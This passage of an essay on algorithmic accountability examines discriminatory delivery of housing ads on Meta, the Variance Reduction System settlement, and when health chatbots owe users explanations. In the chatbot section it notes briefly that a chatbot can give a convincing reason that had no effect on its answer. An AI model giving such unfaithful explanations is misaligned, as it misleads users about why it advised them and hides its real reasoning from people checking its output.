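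Ali and colleagues ran a set of housing ads in North Carolina with the same targeting, budget and timing. They estimated that the audience was 27% white for a luxury rental ad and 49% white for an ad for a cheap house for sale. A generic ad run alongside them reached a similar audience to the rental ad, so the audience for the cheap house ad was unusually white. Ali and colleagues tested a few ads and don't claim that housing ads in general behave this way.

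Missing one ad does a user almost no harm, but a single delivery system controls who sees many housing ads, and where people live affects much of the rest of their lives. Users can't do much about being left out because they don't know which ads they missed. Advertisers may not know either, and some told ProPublica they were surprised that they couldn't reach a diverse audience even when they tried. Regulators can act on the pattern, so they are the natural audience for an explanation.

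Even outsiders can find part of the model-level answer. Ali and colleagues ran ads with pictures that typically appeal to men or to women, but made the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The ads still reached different shares of men and women, much as they did when the pictures were visible. People couldn't have been responding to what they saw, so the platform was almost certainly classifying the images automatically and predicting who would be interested.

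This doesn't explain why predicted interest in a house differs by race. Past clicks may reflect who could afford to buy and where they already lived, but the experiment didn't test that. Other advertisers also affect the result. When Ali and colleagues ran the same ad with different budgets, the audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest, apparently because advertisers compete harder for women. Studying the ad or the predictions about it wouldn't reveal what rival companies will pay.

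The American government took action without settling these questions. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, it sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in June 2022 over discrimination in housing ads. Meta settled, paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. This system adjusts bids so that the people who see an ad resemble the people who were eligible to see it. If the eligible audience is half men and the actual audience is 40% men, then

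variance = ½ × (|50% − 40%| + |50% − 60%|) = 10%

Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race. The Justice Department said Meta would remain under court oversight through 27 June 2026.

To test the system, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had to estimate the eligible audience from the average result of the ads that used the system. Those ads would appear to match the eligible audience even if their results were merely consistent with one another. With the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. Neither figure depends on the audience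 estimate.

Imana and colleagues also found that the target is a poor measure of access. It counts views instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance by sex if the eligible audience were evenly split. And because every ad above a minimum size counts equally, Meta could meet the target for race while ignoring the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of political ads, which they used as a stand-in, the largest 19% received 78.9% of views.

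The settlement takes the eligible audience as given, so it doesn't show that regulators can reduce a disparity without a structural analysis. Suppose a letting company uploads a list of its past tenants as the audience, and 90% of them are white because the company used to turn Black applicants away. If 90% of the ad's views went to white users, its variance could be zero. The regulator would need to know the company's history to see anything wrong.

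Housing ads therefore need a structural analysis, even though a single ad seems trivial. A regulator or independent researchers should carry it out, using data that only Meta has. Meta gives the outside reviewer appointed under the settlement summary figures and no information on costs, which isn't enough. Advertisers need an account of design choices, including how the system affects their reach and costs. Users can't get an explanation of an ad that never appeared, but they can benefit from the regulator's findings.

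The same platform doesn't owe anyone a study of why country music ads reach white listeners.

### Domain as a first filter

Some uses of models in healthcare need no explanation at all, unlike the double-booked appointments. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how many clean sheets it will need tomorrow, and keeps two days' supply in reserve. A bad forecast means an extra load of washing. Patients lose nothing, and staff can correct the forecast by checking how many sheets are left.

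A bank's forecast of how much money each cash machine will need is similar, as long as empty machines are rare. If the machines in one poor district ran out every Friday, residents who can't pay by card in shops might be unable to buy food. The bank would then have to go through the steps again, even though the domain, model and target hadn't changed.

Domain is therefore useful only as a first filter. An organisation with many systems could reasonably start with those that affect people's health, housing, income or liberty, but not everything in those areas needs an explanation, and some things elsewhere do. Someone who filtered by domain alone would probably put housing ads under marketing and double-booking under office administration, and miss both. It is better to consider each kind of decision together with the question being asked about it.

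### A chatbot with no fixed purpose

Even the first filter is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong et al., 2025) describes five personal uses of AI for health and arranges them by the AI Act's risk levels, from assessing symptoms before a medical appointment (high risk) to suggesting tasty alternatives to unhealthy food (low risk). One chatbot can do all five in a single conversation and then help with a mortgage application.

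Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that Americans use chatbots to diagnose themselves and to understand information from their doctors, and that nearly all of these users find the answers helpful.

A helpful answer can still be unsafe. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use a chatbot or their usual sources of information. People did better with online searches or their own judgement than with a chatbot. Yet StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) notes that the chatbots recognised the condition in nearly every case when the researchers gave them the same information directly.

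The participants only imagined being ill, and the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. Newer models may handle such conversations better, but they still make errors. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test on 100 clinical cases in which 8.9% of the best model's answers and 24.5% of the worst model's could have caused severe harm. The test measured potential harm in selected cases, so these figures are not the rate at which everyday users get hurt.

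Suppose a user with a bad headache asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital, and it recommends rest. The user wants to know why it didn't recommend hospital. The user makes the final decision, but could die if the answer is wrong. Even rare errors could also affect many people, since a chatbot that handled a million health conversations a day and wrongly reassured one person in 10,000 would mislead 100 people every day.

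The company has no authority over the user, who can ignore the advice or try another chatbot. Someone who can't afford a doctor has less choice. Either way, the stakes are high enough to support a claim to an explanation, and the user could act on one immediately.

The user needs to know which symptoms led to the advice and which would have changed it. A counterfactual such as "go to hospital now if you also have a stiff neck" could prompt the user to mention a symptom they left out. This is a model-level explanation, but the company must test whether it matches the model's behaviour, because a chatbot can give a convincing reason that had no effect on its answer. If the symptoms are serious, telling the user to see a doctor is more useful than any explanation.

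A health regulator would ask why people did badly with chatbots that recognised the conditions when tested without users. Studying the model alone can't answer this, because the problem arises when people use it. The company should at least give the regulator an account of design choices that says which health uses it tested, and whether it tested them with ordinary people or only with exam questions. A structural analysis would be justified if the failures were concentrated in one group, such as people who had never had a regular doctor and so didn't know which symptoms to mention.

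The company can't do this work once for the whole product, because the stakes may change from one message to the next. It could instead set rules for kinds of conversation, so that a question about symptoms triggers an explanation but a request for a recipe doesn't. Classifying systems by intended purpose, as the AI Act does, works better when a company gives part of its product a definite use. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes one such case. But people can still ask about a headache outside that space, where the answer matters just as much.

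### Where careful users could disagree

Two people could follow all six steps honestly and reach different answers. In the clinic case, one might focus on the 1,000 lost hours, and the other on the fact that hardly any patient loses more than a few. The procedure specifies which delays to add together, but not how many small losses equal a large one.

They could also choose different questions. A bank that asks only why it refused Ruth may never look beyond her credit file, whereas a city council that asks about her district will need the district's lending history. Whoever picks the question can therefore strongly influence the output. Letting the people affected and their representatives add questions would reduce this danger, but someone would still have to decide which ones deserve an answer.

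The boundary between a design choice and a social condition can be unclear too. If patients miss appointments because the clinic closes at five, one person might blame the clinic's opening hours and another the working hours of people in low-paid jobs. Both could be right, and the clinic might respond to either explanation by opening in the evening.

Other disagreements are about whether to weigh costs at all. Mun and colleagues found that people who thought a use of AI unacceptable were more likely to argue from rules than from costs and benefits. Someone who believes a court must always give its reasons won't accept the sixth step as grounds for withholding them, however expensive they are to provide.

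Evidence sometimes settles a dispute that looks like a conflict of values. Meta's system made ad audiences more balanced but also smaller, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that was worth it. Imana and colleagues then tested splitting an ad's budget instead, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.
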